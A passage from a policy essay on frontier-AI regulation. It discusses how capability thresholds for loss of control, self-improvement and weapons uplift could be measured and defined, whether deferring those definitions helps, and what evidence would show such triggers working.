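Measurement may be harder to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that no agreed ways exist to measure loss of control, AI's ability to improve itself, or even its usefulness for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The framework leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. The institute compares this with a 2022 law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still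 not decided which incidents count.

If legislators agree on a trigger but leave its definition for later, they only postpone the negotiation. By the time they define it, the companies will know whose model is close to the threshold, and the advantage of agreeing early will be gone.

Supporters can reply that a rough measure is good enough if not much depends on it. A low threshold could require a developer to report a model and admit evaluators, as the EU's compute threshold does in part, and a mistake would mean some extra time and paperwork for the company. Blocking a model would require stronger evidence, which the evaluators would have had a chance to collect by then. Using such thresholds between countries would still require each government to trust measurements made in the other country. The United States and China might start with a trigger that only obliges them to talk.

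A trigger is of little use if evaluators disagree about whether the same model has crossed it, so repeated tests by separate teams would be useful evidence even before any law passes. It would also count against the approach if companies kept raising their own thresholds as their models neared them. The best evidence for the approach would be a developer giving up a profitable launch because an evaluator it had not chosen found that its model had crossed the trigger.
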